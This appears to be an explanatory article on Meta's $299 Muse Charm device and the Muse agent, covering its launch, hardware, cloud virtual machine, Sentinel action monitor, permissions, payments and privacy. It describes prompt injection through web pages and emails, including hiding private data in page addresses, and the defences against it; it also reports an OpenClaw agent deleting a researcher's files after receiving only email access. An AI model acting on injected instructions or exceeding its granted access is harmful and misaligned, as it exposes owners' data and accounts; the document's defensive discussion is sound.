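# Meta's Muse Charm, a $299 pocket device for the Muse AI agent

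## What the Muse Charm is and how it reached the market

The Muse Charm is a palm-sized device for talking to Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, put it on sale in the United States in December 2026 for $299. The user presses a button on the side and makes a request, and Muse answers or carries out the task. The Charm has a small touchscreen, two cameras and its own 5G connection, so it can work with no phone nearby. It does not replace a phone, because it has no ordinary voice calls, text messages or emergency calling, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s $299 Muse Charm can leave your phone behind after setup* (2026).

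Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Debuts Dedicated ‘Charm’ Device for Using Muse AI* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, likened the Muse Charm to a Tamagotchi, the digital pet of the 1990s. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta’s Charm gadget carries CEO Zuckerberg’s big AI ambitions* (2026), a Reuters story, described it as the size of a pocket watch. The screen shows an animated character, the owner's version of Muse, whose name, look and voice the owner picks. A Meta design lab under Alan Dye, who used to run interface design at Apple, developed the device with the company's Superintelligence AI group.

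### What a personal AI agent does

A personal AI agent is software that carries out tasks for one person, such as booking or buying, and keeps working between conversations, whereas a chatbot replies to a message and then waits for the next one. A traveller hoping for a cheaper flight to Rome has to keep asking a chatbot for current fares and then fill in the airline's form. An agent can check the fare over several days, message the traveller when it drops, and book the flight once the traveller agrees. Meta's product page for the Charm shows a similar example, with a price update on the device's small screen and an offer to book a cheaper flight to Rome.

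An agent therefore needs a computer that stays on while its owner does other things. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), describes a dedicated secure computer with its own browser. This is a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on Meta's servers, and Muse keeps working on it after the user closes the app, as TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026) reported. Users decide which services Muse can reach, and it needs their approval before a sensitive step such as sending an email or completing a purchase, according to iClarified's *Meta Launches Muse, a Personal AI Agent That Handles Everyday Tasks* (2026). Because the heavy computing happens on Meta's servers, a small device like the Charm only has to pass on requests and show results.

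Muse launched as a chat window resembling a text thread, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, and people can talk to it as they would to a chatbot. It differs from a chatbot in what people ask it to do. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the product, lists cancelling subscriptions, negotiating a cable bill and selling a car among the jobs Muse takes on.

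OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, already had a following among programmers in September 2026, but few people outside that group used agents. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) called Muse's release one of the first times a major technology company had offered an agent to the mass market.

### The Muse names

Meta uses the name Muse for an agent, AI models and a device. The agent is called simply Muse, and Muse Spark is the family of AI models it ran on at launch. A model is a trained system that generates responses to requests. The agent is built around the model and adds a browser, a memory of its owner's preferences and access to the accounts its owner has connected. Muse Wonder is a newer and more capable model, which Meta introduced on 12 October 2026 in a post of that name. The Muse Charm is the device, and it isn't required to use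 Muse. The agent has its own app for iPhones and Android phones and is also available on the web and through WhatsApp, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reported.

Meta used the name Muse for its models before it used it for the agent. When the company released Muse Spark in April 2026, Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as the first member of a Muse family of models. It came from Meta Superintelligence Labs, an AI group the company had set up the year before, and was a clean break from Llama, Meta's earlier line of models. Version 1.3 followed on 2 September, with better performance in coding and multi-step agent work. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said in an interview for Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) that the improvements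 would help with products such as personal agents. Six days after releasing version 1.3, Meta released the agent and called it simply Muse. In articles from the spring and summer of 2026, "Muse" therefore usually refers to the models.

### From the agent's launch to the device's sale

Muse launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, introduced it on social media as an agent that "works 24/7 to get things done for you" (The National, 2026). By 18 September Muse was first in Apple's US App Store, and by 21 September it had passed 2.5 million downloads, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower that Parekh cites. ChatGPT's app had 3.1 million downloads in its first 13 days.

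Downloads are a poor measure of use, and the figures for use were lower. *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, cites both Zuckerberg's statement that "millions" had tried Muse and a report of more than 500,000 users in the first week. The numbers cover different periods, so both may be right.

On 23 September, fifteen days after the agent's launch, Zuckerberg showed the Charm at Meta Connect, the company's yearly product conference. He saved it as a surprise for the end of his keynote, in the style of Steve Jobs. TechRadar's *Meta’s one more thing?* reported that Zuckerberg quickly said the device was not ready and that he hoped to ship it by the holidays. Meta did not give a price, but Bloomberg had heard from people familiar with the plans that the Charm would cost about as much as a smartwatch.

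Companies do not develop hardware in two weeks, so Meta must have started on the Charm before it knew whether the public would want Muse. Part of the software was not yet available either. Owners control the Charm mainly by voice, but Muse had launched as a text chat. Meta announced real-time voice conversation, along with other new abilities for the agent, at the same event as the Charm.

A press report on 19 November put the price at $300. Meta's own figure, when orders opened, was $299.

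Accounts differ on whether the Charm went on sale on 1 December or 3 December. The earlier date is correct for orders. MacRumors' *Meta Launches $299 Muse Charm* (2026) reported on 1 December that Meta had opened orders that day and set the launch for 3 December. Buyers had to ask Muse to order one for them, as Bell's *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299* (2026) reported the same day. Meta's product page showed the price next to a "Notify me" button, which GeekRadar still found there on 2 December. The page therefore made the Charm look unavailable, although anyone with the Muse app could already order it.

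Meta formally announced the Charm on 3 December. Its *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026) said that people could now buy the device at Meta's own Meta Lab stores as well as through Muse, where it had been available to order for two days.

The confusion over the dates probably comes from reports published on 3 December. *Muse Charm* (Tsai, 2026), a blog post, repeats MacRumors' sentence that Meta "today opened orders", so a reader who goes by the post's date will place the event two days late. *Muse Charm launches in the US* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported the 3 December announcement as the launch.

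### Why Meta wanted its own device

Muse already worked on phones and computers, and Zuckerberg's practical argument at Connect for a separate $299 device was speed. He said that for anyone not wearing smart glasses, the Charm would be "by far the fastest way to talk to your Muse" and to show it what was going on around them (Fried, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions*). The Charm takes one press, whereas a phone user has to unlock the screen and find the app. Meta's product page advertises this with the line "No apps to open".

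Hutchinson interprets the pitch as offering people a way to give Muse tasks as they think of them. That suits an agent better than a chatbot, because an errand can take seconds to describe and hours to complete, so the user doesn't need a large screen or a keyboard, or to stay and watch. Still, the Charm saves only seconds compared with using a phone, which most potential buyers already carry. Nobody outside Meta had yet used the Charm in daily life when Zuckerberg described it.

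Meta sells several lines of AI glasses, and at Connect it said that Muse would reach them "in the coming months". It offered the Charm for times when people aren't wearing glasses, and for people who never wear them. Meta repeated the point in its December announcement, which described Muse as ready to help people who were away from a phone or computer, or not wearing their AI glasses. Hutchinson notes that many businesses have banned Meta's glasses for fear that wearers will record people without their knowledge. The Charm also has cameras, so it may meet the same objection.

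Zuckerberg also tied the device to Meta's much larger plan for "personal superintelligence", the company's phrase for a future AI, far more capable than today's, that would help each person pursue their own goals. He called Muse the centrepiece of the company's vision and said he expected it to grow into such a system for billions of people. Wang was more measured at the agent's launch, describing Muse to Axios as an early but big step in that direction.

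The plan is a shift from Meta's earlier bet on virtual reality and the metaverse, the immersive digital world after which the company renamed itself in 2021. Zuckerberg admitted at Connect that he had expected these to reach a mass market before AI did. He now thinks that AI will come first and will be "much bigger and more important", so Meta has turned to building "the best devices for personal superintelligence". Reality Labs, the division responsible for the earlier work, has lost more than $85 billion since 2021. Meta plans capital spending of up to $145 billion in 2026 alone, much of it on infrastructure, and a popular agent with its own hardware would give investors a visible result of that spending.

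Another motive is to reduce Meta's dependence on Apple and Google. On a phone, Muse is an app on an operating system that one of those companies controls, and that company decides what apps may do and how quickly users can reach them. A Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg says that Meta has long sought to escape this position with a platform of its own, and that the Charm lets people bypass the phone's AI apps. *Meta Connect 2026*, from the analyst firm Techsponential, similarly describes Meta's search for a platform it could control, first in the metaverse and then in smart glasses.

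This interpretation comes mostly from observers. Zuckerberg took repeated digs at Apple during the event, but in the remarks that the press quoted, the closest any executive came to making the argument was when Alex Himel, Meta's vice president of wearables, told Fried that AI is "what's going to enable the next big platform". The interpretation is still plausible, since the Charm runs a new operating system that Meta designed for it. But the Charm is not yet fully independent of other companies' phones, because a new owner has to pair it with an iPhone or an Android phone and finish the setup in two of Meta's apps.

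Competition may help explain why Zuckerberg showed the Charm some ten weeks before anyone could order it, when it was not ready and had no price. OpenAI has spent billions of dollars on a hardware division, and Apple is also working on small AI devices. Fried described Meta as the first technology giant to unveil plans for this new category, and Techsponential wrote that Meta was rushing the Charm out before the end of the year to get ahead of OpenAI.

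## Design and hardware

The group behind the Charm is the Future Design Studio, a small team at Meta led by Billy Sorrentino. Its first designers joined in February 2026, and the device reached Meta's stores on 3 December that year. Sorrentino came from Apple with Alan Dye, who is now Meta's chief design officer. Tsai noted Dye's departure from Apple on 3 December 2025.

Both men became known for their software work at Apple. Dye ran Human Interface Design, the team that decides how Apple's software looks and responds to touch, for years. Sorrentino led the teams behind visionOS, the operating system of the Vision Pro headset, and Liquid Glass, the translucent style Apple gave its software in 2025. Before Apple, he was creative director at the magazine Wired. These careers may help explain why the Charm's most distinctive feature is what appears on its screen, while its body is a plain rounded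 square.

The two described their work in an interview in New York on 30 November 2026 for Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026). Sorrentino wants to keep the studio under 20 designers, all very experienced. Some come from fields that an electronics company might not think to hire from, such as fashion, sound design and illustration. Those backgrounds suit a product that people hang from their clothes and talk to, and that has a cartoon character on its screen. Sorrentino said the designers depend on working closely with Meta's engineers and AI teams.

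### From a 3D print to a product

The Charm started as an experiment with a 3D-printed object rather than from a design brief, and the studio turned it into a finished product in less than a year. A 3D printer can produce a plastic shell in hours, so designers can judge how a device feels in the hand or pocket before anyone builds the electronics.

Dye told Cool Hunting that he joined Meta for the chance to treat new technologies as "design material". Sorrentino makes a similar point, that every new tool is cold until an artist "warms it with intent". Most of the Charm's warmth comes from its animated character, without which the device would be a small screen with a microphone.

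Sorrentino also had to persuade a company used to releasing products quickly, and fixing them in public, that polish was worth the time. His motto is "slow is smooth, and smooth is fast", but the Charm's schedule fits it poorly. Three days after Zuckerberg showed the device at Meta Connect, Kashif (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Charm* that only a few working prototypes existed and that Meta had not finalized the production materials. Orders opened nine weeks later, which left little time to refine the physical object, although the designers could keep improving the software after the hardware was final.

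Dye and Sorrentino also hoped the design would earn the trust of people who are wary of Meta. The button that the owner presses to start talking and the fingerprint sensor that keeps other people out both fit that aim. The friendly character probably helps too, since it makes the device look more like a toy than a recorder. But good design can only partly address the worry about Meta, which is mainly about what the company does with data, and nobody can see that by looking at the device. Josh Rubin, who interviewed the two designers, carried a Charm afterwards to find out whether it could be useful without access to his data.

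### Size, screen and controls

The Muse Charm has an OLED touchscreen that measures roughly 2 inches diagonally. Each pixel in an OLED screen produces its own light, so black areas use almost no power, which is useful in a device with room for only a small battery. If the screen is square, each side is about 1.4 inches (36 mm) long. Ubergizmo's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) compared the whole device to an Apple Watch, and the larger Apple Watches have screens of about 2 inches.

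The screen has little room for text. It mostly shows the character and switches to short pieces of information when Muse has something to report. Examples on Meta's product page include a forecast of a rainy weekend with an offer to find something to do indoors, a reminder to leave for a birthday party and bring the cake, and notes that appear during a meeting.

The finished Charm has a side button that wakes Muse and a fingerprint sensor that seems to be part of the same button. Kashif describes pressing the sensor to start a request, Cool Hunting describes a single touch on it, and Gizchina's *Meta Muse Charm Is Here* (2026) says the owner presses the side button and unlocks the device with a fingerprint. A sensor inside the button would fit all three descriptions and would let one press both wake the Charm and check who is holding it. Accounts of the controls changed between September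 and December. TechRadar's earlier *Meta just announced an AI Tamagotchi*, written from the stage presentation, mentioned no visible buttons and concluded that the owner would use the touchscreen.

The check matters because Muse can make purchases and use its owner's other accounts. A Charm is also easy to lose, as TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget with its own* (2026) points out. Without a lock, anyone who found one could give instructions to the owner's agent.

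### Cameras and sound

The Charm has a 5-megapixel front camera and a 9-megapixel rear camera, according to Gizchina. These resolutions are modest next to a current phone's, but the cameras are mainly for showing things to Muse, so a picture only has to be sharp enough for an AI model to recognise an object or read print. An owner can point the Charm at a poster and ask about the event, or hold up a product and have Muse add it to a shopping list. The rear camera is best for these uses because the owner can watch the screen while aiming it.

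The microphones pick up requests, and Muse replies through the speaker. The microphones also let the Charm take notes in meetings, a use Meta includes in the title of its product page, "Pocketable AI Agent and Notetaker". Taking notes requires more of the hardware than taking a request, because a person making a request holds the Charm close, while in a meeting it has to pick up several people from wherever it is lying.

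### Connections, battery and protection

The Charm connects to the internet over Wi-Fi or over 5G from the US carrier Verizon. Almost everything it does requires a connection, because Muse handles requests on Meta's servers. 5G lets the Charm work away from Wi-Fi without borrowing a phone's connection, and Gizchina considers it the device's biggest advantage. The Charm also has Bluetooth.

Meta claims a battery life of up to 24 hours, but heavy use of the screen, cameras and 5G radio should shorten it, since they all share one small battery. Even at the full 24 hours, owners would need to charge the Charm every day.

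The Charm is rated IP54 for protection against dust and water. The 5, on a scale up to 6, means that some dust may get in, but not enough to stop the device working. The 4 means that it is protected against splashes from any direction. The Charm should therefore survive light rain or a spilled drink, but the rating does not cover being dropped into a sink of water or put through a washing machine. Many recent phones are rated IP68, which covers being under water for a limited time. The difference matters because Meta expects people to carry the Charm outdoors, often on the outside of a bag.

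### Software and missing specifications

Meta's new operating system for the Charm has to recognise the owner, capture sound and pictures, stay connected and animate the character. This is a narrower range of tasks than that of a phone's operating system, which has to run thousands of apps from other companies.

Gizchina's list of the specifications Meta has confirmed omits the Charm's weight, exact dimensions, processor, memory and battery capacity. The processor matters less than it would in a phone, but it still affects how quickly the device wakes and how long the battery lasts. The weight would be useful to know because the Charm hangs from a strap.

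The colours are also unclear. The Charm that Zuckerberg showed on stage was silver, with a thick black border around the screen. Cool Hunting published a Meta photograph with "Smoke" in its file name, which is probably the name of a finish.

### The character on the screen

TechRadar considers the customisable character central to the experience. An agent may spend an hour on a task and have nothing to show for most of that time. During the wait, an animation of the character can show that the agent is working, as a progress bar or spinning wheel does in ordinary software. A photograph in GadgetBond's *Meta launches Muse Charm, a $299 pocket AI companion* (2026) shows the character sitting at a laptop, which an owner could take to mean that Muse is busy. On Meta's product page, the character listens after the owner presses the button. This pose shows the owner, and perhaps people nearby,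 that the microphones are on.

A character can make the software seem more effective than it is. A figure typing at a laptop looks diligent even when the task is going badly, so the owner still has to check the result.

### The Tamagotchi comparison

Many of the first reports compared the Charm to a Tamagotchi. Bell, writing for Engadget, called it "Tamagotchi-like", as did Tom's Guide's *Meta is making a Tamagotchi-like AI companion for the AI era*. The Japanese company Bandai released the original Tamagotchi in 1996. It was an egg-shaped toy on a keychain, with three buttons and a small black-and-white screen that showed a digital creature. The owner had to feed the creature and clean up after it, and it died if neglected.

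The Charm looks like a Tamagotchi. Both are small enough to hang from a keyring, and both show a cartoon creature on a screen that takes up most of the front. Both also interrupt their owners. A Tamagotchi beeped when its virtual pet was hungry, and the Charm offers unprompted suggestions and reminders.

The comparison with a Tamagotchi fails because the two devices have different purposes. The Tamagotchi game consisted entirely of looking after a creature. Muse is meant to take chores off its owner's hands, and nothing bad happens to its character if the owner leaves the device in a drawer for a week. In September, TechRadar hoped that the Charm would prove "much more functional" than the toy.

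Muse runs on Meta's servers and is also available on the owner's phone, so an owner who loses a Charm still has the agent. Through Muse, the Charm can also reach its owner's email and spend money. A Tamagotchi's creature, by contrast, existed only inside the toy, which had no internet connection and held no information about its owner. People who think of the Charm as a digital pet may underestimate how much access they are giving it.

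### Whether the Charm is a wearable

Reports differ on whether the Charm is a wearable. MacRumors called it "a wearable device" in the passage that Tsai quotes. TechRadar wrote that "you don't wear it", but also mentioned what looked like a wrist strap hanging from the bottom. TechRadar published its article the day after the stage presentation, more than two months before the Charm and its accessories went on sale.

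Meta's later photographs show people wearing or carrying the Charm on a strap. In one published by GadgetBond, it hangs from a person's trousers on a black strap. The file name of the "Smoke" photograph describes the device as carried "crossbody", on a long strap across the chest. Gizchina reports that the device comes with a strap, and TechSpot reports that Meta also sells cases and other straps for attaching it to a bag or keys.

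The Charm is best described as a handheld device that people can also wear as an accessory, like the trinkets it is named after. Wearables usually work because they are on the body. A smartwatch measures the pulse through the skin, and the camera in smart glasses points where the wearer is looking. Wearing the Charm on a strap adds no function of this kind, and it works equally well from a pocket. Its owner has to reach for it, press the button, and aim the rear camera by hand. Meta itself calls the device "pocketable".

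## How a spoken request becomes a finished task

After the owner presses the button, Muse works on the request in a virtual machine that serves only that owner, and the result appears on the screen. A separate system called Sentinel checks what the agent tries to send out.

### Setting up the Charm

A new owner needs a phone, a Wi-Fi network and two apps signed in to the same Meta account. According to GeekRadar, which draws on Meta's help pages, the owner uses the Meta AI app to pair the Charm over Bluetooth, pick a Wi-Fi network and manage the device's settings. The Muse app handles the agent's preferences and its connections to other services. The Charm won't work until the owner has also finished the steps in the Muse app.

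Setup requires Wi-Fi, even for people who plan to use the Charm mostly over Verizon's network. After setup, the device tries to connect over Wi-Fi first, then its own 5G service if the owner has activated it, and finally the internet connection of a nearby paired phone over Bluetooth. Owners can also pair headphones to hear Muse in private.

Much of what the Charm can do depends on which services its owner connects. SiliconANGLE lists email, calendar, financial, health and fitness, and smart home apps among those Muse needs for its work. Without any of them connected, an owner can still ask about the weather, but Muse can't check whether they are free on Friday.

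### From the button to the agent

The owner presses the side button to wake Muse, a fingerprint check confirms who is holding the device, and the owner starts talking. A real-time voice model processes speech as it arrives and answers aloud almost at once, so the owner can clear up a detail as they would on the phone. Many older voice assistants turned a whole sentence into text, wrote a reply and then read it out, with a delay at each step.

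Some requests, such as asking the time in Rome, end there with one spoken answer, while a request to find a cheaper flight to Rome goes on to the agent.

Muse's phone apps and website connect directly and securely to the owner's virtual machine, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, published this account on the day Muse launched, two weeks before Zuckerberg showed the Charm. The Charm probably connects the same way. Since the agent and its data are on that one machine, an owner should be able to start a task on the Charm and finish it on a phone.

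### The owner's computer in the cloud

Meta calls the virtual machine Muse Secure VM. It runs Linux and has a browser, storage and enough computing power for jobs such as compiling code the agent has written. It holds the agent, the owner's files, and the data and login details for connected services. Sheasha calls it the "system of record", meaning it keeps the authoritative copy of everything the owner puts into Muse.

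The agent program, which Meta's engineers call Hatch, works in a loop. It gives the AI model the request and the relevant background, and the model responds with a next step, such as opening a web page. The program carries out the step and gives the model the result, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or needs the owner. For bigger jobs, Muse can start subagents that work on different parts at the same time. It can also schedule jobs to run at set times, such as checking a price every morning.

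Muse reaches other services through connectors or the browser. A connector uses a service's API, the channel a company provides for other software to exchange data with it directly. Meta worked with the providers on the first connectors and wrote detailed instructions for Muse on using each one. Muse can also write its own connectors for services that have an API. For everything else, it uses the browser, clicking and filling in forms as a person would. The owner can watch it do this, according to Axios.

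The AI model runs outside the owner's virtual machine. Muse sends limited data out of the machine for inference (computing the model's response) and telemetry (technical reports that engineers use to monitor the service). The machine is therefore less self-contained than the phrase "your own cloud computer" suggests. Who can read the data on it is a separate question that depends partly on Meta's policies.

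Meta divided the virtual machine into two parts because it expects someone to eventually trick the agent. Muse reads web pages and emails written by strangers, which could contain instructions that the model mistakes for its owner's. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Meta acknowledges that nobody has solved it, as The Rundown AI's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition* (2026) noted.

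The agent and its tools run in a closed-off area that Sheasha calls the runtime cell. The cell has its own file system and blocks some of the requests that programs normally make to the core of the operating system. Administrator rights inside the cell do not apply outside it, so an attacker who gained control of the agent would still be inside the cell. More sensitive data and the services that protect it stay outside. One of these services uses separate models and classifiers to check the main AI model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other threats.

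This design limits the damage from an attack or a mistake but doesn't prevent either. Sheasha writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". Meta's staff had been using the agent since early 2026, and Sheasha admits that giving it access to their inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned".

### The model behind Muse

Muse launched on the Muse Spark model, presumably version 1.3. Sheasha says Meta's training focused on teaching the model to use unfamiliar software tools without first seeing examples, follow instructions through a long series of steps, recognise possible prompt injection and coordinate several agents.

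The newer Muse Wonder went first to developers, not to the agent. In *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, Meta promised that Wonder would "soon power experiences in Muse" and that paying subscribers would get it first. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* that a second version, Muse Wonder Full, was only for Muse Code subscribers.

Which model a Charm owner uses in December 2026 may therefore depend on whether they pay for Muse. Subscribers are the most likely to have Wonder, while people on the free tier may still be using Spark. The model runs on Meta's servers, so Meta can switch it without altering the Charm.

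The upgrade could matter for long errands, where an agent might forget halfway through a booking that the user wanted an aisle seat. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes two of Wonder's features, Active Memory and Active Focus, as ways to keep track of what matters to the user while working towards a goal. Keverenge adds that they should help agents recover from mistakes.

### How Sentinel checks the agent

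Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, but outside the runtime cell, and Muse cannot override it. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the owner. According to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval.

Muse has separate permissions for reading and writing. Reading means fetching information, such as the contents of an inbox or the events in a calendar. Writing means changing or sending something. An owner can let Muse read email without letting it send any. Axios reported that owners can also limit a permission to one task, service or transaction, or to a limited period. For instance, someone looking for a flat might let Muse send messages to one letting agent for a week.

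A mistake in reading usually leads to a bad answer, which the owner can ignore, but a mistake in writing can send an email to the wrong person or delete something. Axios recounted in its report on Muse's launch that Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, gave the agent OpenClaw access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac. OpenClaw is a different product, but the incident shows why permission to read someone's email shouldn't let an agent do other things as well.

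An agent can leak private information just by opening a web page. To open the page, it sends a request, and an attacker who has tricked the agent could make it hide private information in the address. This is a good reason to check all outgoing traffic, not only emails and purchases.

Muse asks the owner before sensitive steps but can carry on with low-risk tasks the owner has already authorised. Meta chose not to require approval for every action, and executives told Axios that people who receive constant requests start to approve them without thinking. But if Muse treats too few steps as sensitive, the owner may find out about a mistake only after it happens. Muse keeps a record of everything it has done and plans to do, so the owner can then trace what went wrong.

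Sentinel is better at enforcing permissions than at catching misunderstood requests. If Muse picks a flight on the wrong Friday, the purchase looks much like the correct one, and Sentinel probably won't stop it if the owner approves the payment. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* warned that an agent able to fill in forms and buy things can also quickly fill in the wrong form or buy the wrong thing.

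### Passwords and payments

Muse can sign in to an account without having access to the password. The login details go into secure storage outside the runtime cell. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reported that Muse works with surrogate tokens, which stand in for the real details. The agent can use a token to complete a task but can't read the password from it. Meta says the same protection covers passwords that owners type into Muse's browser themselves.

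This protects the password, but once Muse has signed in to an email account, it can read whatever its permissions allow. An attacker who tricked the agent could misuse that access without the password. Owners therefore still have to choose permissions carefully.

Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, where the owner stores a card. When Muse reaches a checkout and the owner approves the purchase, Link generates a single-use card number for the shop to charge. Neither Muse nor the shop receives the real card details, and someone who later steals the shop's payment records can't reuse the number.

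Link also covers damaged or lost items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. These protections mostly suit goods and help less when Muse correctly buys a service that the owner didn't want.

Anyone who ordered a Charm through Muse will have approved a purchase this way before the device arrives. GeekRadar noted that Engadget had to set up a payment method when it tried ordering through Muse.

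### What Muse remembers

Muse keeps information from one conversation to the next, and Meta says the agent can act on details a person has mentioned only once. Meta's examples include turning a recipe video the owner saved on Instagram into a grocery list, and taking friends' dietary restrictions into account before inviting them to dinner.

Memory is especially useful on the Charm because people speak in shorthand. Muse can carry out "Book the usual hotel" only if it has a record of which hotel that is.

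The agent can also make mistakes because of what it remembers. An owner's friend who has started eating meat again may keep receiving vegetarian menus, and the owner may never find out why. Owners can tell Muse to forget specific things, but they first have to notice that a remembered detail is causing the problem.

### A cheaper flight to Rome

Meta's picture of the Rome price alert shows only one moment in the task. PhocusWire, a travel industry publication, looked at how Muse books flights, and its report has enough detail to fill in the rest.

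Some bookings go through Duffel, a British company that connects other firms' software to airlines' booking systems. In the table below, the owner has not yet bought a ticket and Muse books through Duffel.

| Stage | What happens | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Charm sends the spoken request to Muse | Presses the button and gives the dates, the departure airport and a price limit |
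| Search | Muse checks fares from its virtual machine, over several days if necessary | Nothing |
| Price drop | The Charm shows the new fare and offers to book | Accepts the offer, declines it or asks for details |
| Booking | Muse prepares the booking with Duffel | Supplies any missing passenger details and confirms the flight |
| Payment | Link gives the airline a one-time card number | Approves the payment |
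| Ticket | Duffel issues the ticket and Muse reports back | Should check the names, dates and airports |
| Changes | Duffel monitors the flight and sends word of a cancellation | Chooses what to do next, with help from Duffel's staff if needed |

The owner has to act at four points: the request, the offer, the booking and the payment. Muse may combine some of these in one conversation, but it can't buy a ticket after a price drop without the owner's consent.

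Muse can also book on an airline's own website, but this takes more of the owner's attention. The agent works through the site in its browser and asks the owner to handle logins and approvals. Owners can take over the screen to enter their card details, which is reasonable on a phone or laptop but would be frustrating on a 2-inch screen. An owner who has left the phone at home may have to wait to finish the booking.

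When PhocusWire asked Muse for nonstop flights from Atlanta to London, Muse found options from Duffel and on airlines' sites. Asked why a traveller would choose Duffel, Muse replied that it was "usually the smoother route". That answer deserves some caution, since an agent can be wrong about its own abilities. Muse also listed Shop Pay among the payment methods it could use outside Duffel, though Meta's announcement that week described Shop Pay as "coming soon".

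Fare conditions are the easiest thing to miss, because a price alert on a small screen has little room to explain that a cheaper ticket may exclude a suitcase or a refund. Steve Domin, Duffel's chief executive, told PhocusWire that Meta is responsible for making sure users understand what they are booking. Muse could read the conditions aloud on the Charm, but a careful buyer may prefer to read them on a phone.

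### Notes, reminders and suggestions

The Charm's other functions use the same system, though many end before any payment or approval. For meeting notes, software turns the sound into text and picks out what matters. Note-taking is one of the few uses that require the owner to leave the Charm listening for a long time, so it probably drains the battery more than a quick request. It also records people who haven't agreed to use Muse.

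The notes could be more useful with an agent than with an ordinary recorder. If the group agrees to meet again, the owner can ask Muse to find a time and send the invitations. Muse needs permission to make changes to the calendar before it can add the event.

With reminders, Muse contacts the owner first. In Meta's birthday party example, a phone's calendar could already give the date. But to mention the cake, Muse needs information about it from a conversation or a connected account, and to say when to leave, it needs the address and an estimated travel time. How good a reminder is therefore depends heavily on what the owner has shared.

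The agent can also make suggestions without being asked. To suggest an indoor activity for a rainy weekend, it has to combine the forecast with what it has stored about the owner, then decide whether the suggestion is worth an interruption. A wrong guess only makes the owner glance at the screen, but the owner will soon stop using a device that often guesses wrong.

Questions about what the camera sees combine a picture with speech. If the owner asks whether the date on a concert poster is free, the model has to read the date from the picture before Muse checks the calendar. If the owner then asks for tickets, that request is an errand and needs the same approvals as the flight to Rome.

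Muse can also do research and sort out scheduling in the background.

### Where the chain can break

The Charm probably checks the fingerprint on the device itself, as phones do. But it needs Wi-Fi, mobile coverage or a connected phone nearby to reach the agent, the agent's memory and the connected accounts.

If the connection drops while the owner is speaking, the request may never arrive. Once it has arrived, Muse can keep working through a lost connection, because the virtual machine has its own link to the internet. But the agent can't get an approval from an owner who is out of range, and a cheap fare may expire before the owner reconnects.

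Misunderstandings are harder to notice than lost connections. A voice model can mishear a name or a date, especially on a noisy street, and the agent may then spend hours on the wrong task. The owner can catch such an error at the approval step only by reading the details, so owners may want to ask Muse to repeat the dates before it starts.

Other companies can also stop a task. A website may ask for a login code sent to the owner's phone, or it may change a form that Muse has learned to use. Some businesses don't want agents as customers. The restaurant booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use agents, according to Axios, so a Charm owner who asks Muse to book a table through Resy could lose both the booking and their account.

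## Privacy and security

The Charm collects speech, pictures and a fingerprint, but Muse, the agent behind it, may also have access to the user's email, calendar and financial records, so most privacy questions about the device are about the agent. Meta put a lot of engineering into protecting each user's data from other users and attackers. At launch, however, only Meta's own policy stopped the company from looking at that data.

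### What the Charm and Muse collect

Skimwire's *Meta's $299 Muse Charm is on sale now* (2026) reports that Meta told CNBC the Charm's microphone and cameras turn on only when the owner activates them. But one press can start an hour of meeting notes. Meta may collect more through its glasses, which Fortune (2026) linked to a service reportedly able to gather "continuous audio" and take photos "every few seconds".

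Meta says the fingerprint data stays on the Charm. Most of the rest should end up in the owner's virtual machine.

| Data | When the Charm or Muse collects it | Where it stays | How the owner can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | After the owner presses the button | Virtual machine, as part of the conversation | Controls for saved conversations |
| Photographs | When the owner uses a camera | Probably the virtual machine | Probably the same controls |
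| Fingerprint | At setup, then a check at each unlocking | The Charm | Probably the device's settings |
| Location | Probably when a task needs it, such as a reminder to leave | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meeting notes | While note-taking is on | Probably the virtual machine | Probably by deleting the notes and telling Muse to forget the details |
| Connected accounts | During tasks, including background ones | The original service, with Muse's copies in the virtual machine | Disconnecting the service and telling Muse to forget the details |

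Meta could technically read anything in the virtual machine. The owner's phone and web apps can also access the virtual machine, so anyone who gets into the owner's Muse account may see the same material without having the Charm.

Whether Meta keeps voice recordings or only transcripts matters for privacy, because a recording can identify the speaker and may include other people in the room. Meta did not distinguish between the two in its launch announcement.

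Bell (2026) explained in *How to stop Meta training its AI models* that a setting on Meta's glasses affects whether workers can review the wearer's photos and videos. The Charm may have different rules, but its owners have reason to check them before photographing a medical letter or a child.

Meta has published less about location than about other privacy topics, and its launch announcement for Muse makes no separate promise about it. Muse could learn an owner's location from a calendar entry or a spoken request, even if the device doesn't share its position. When the Charm uses 5G, Verizon also knows roughly where it is, because the network must track which mast is serving it.

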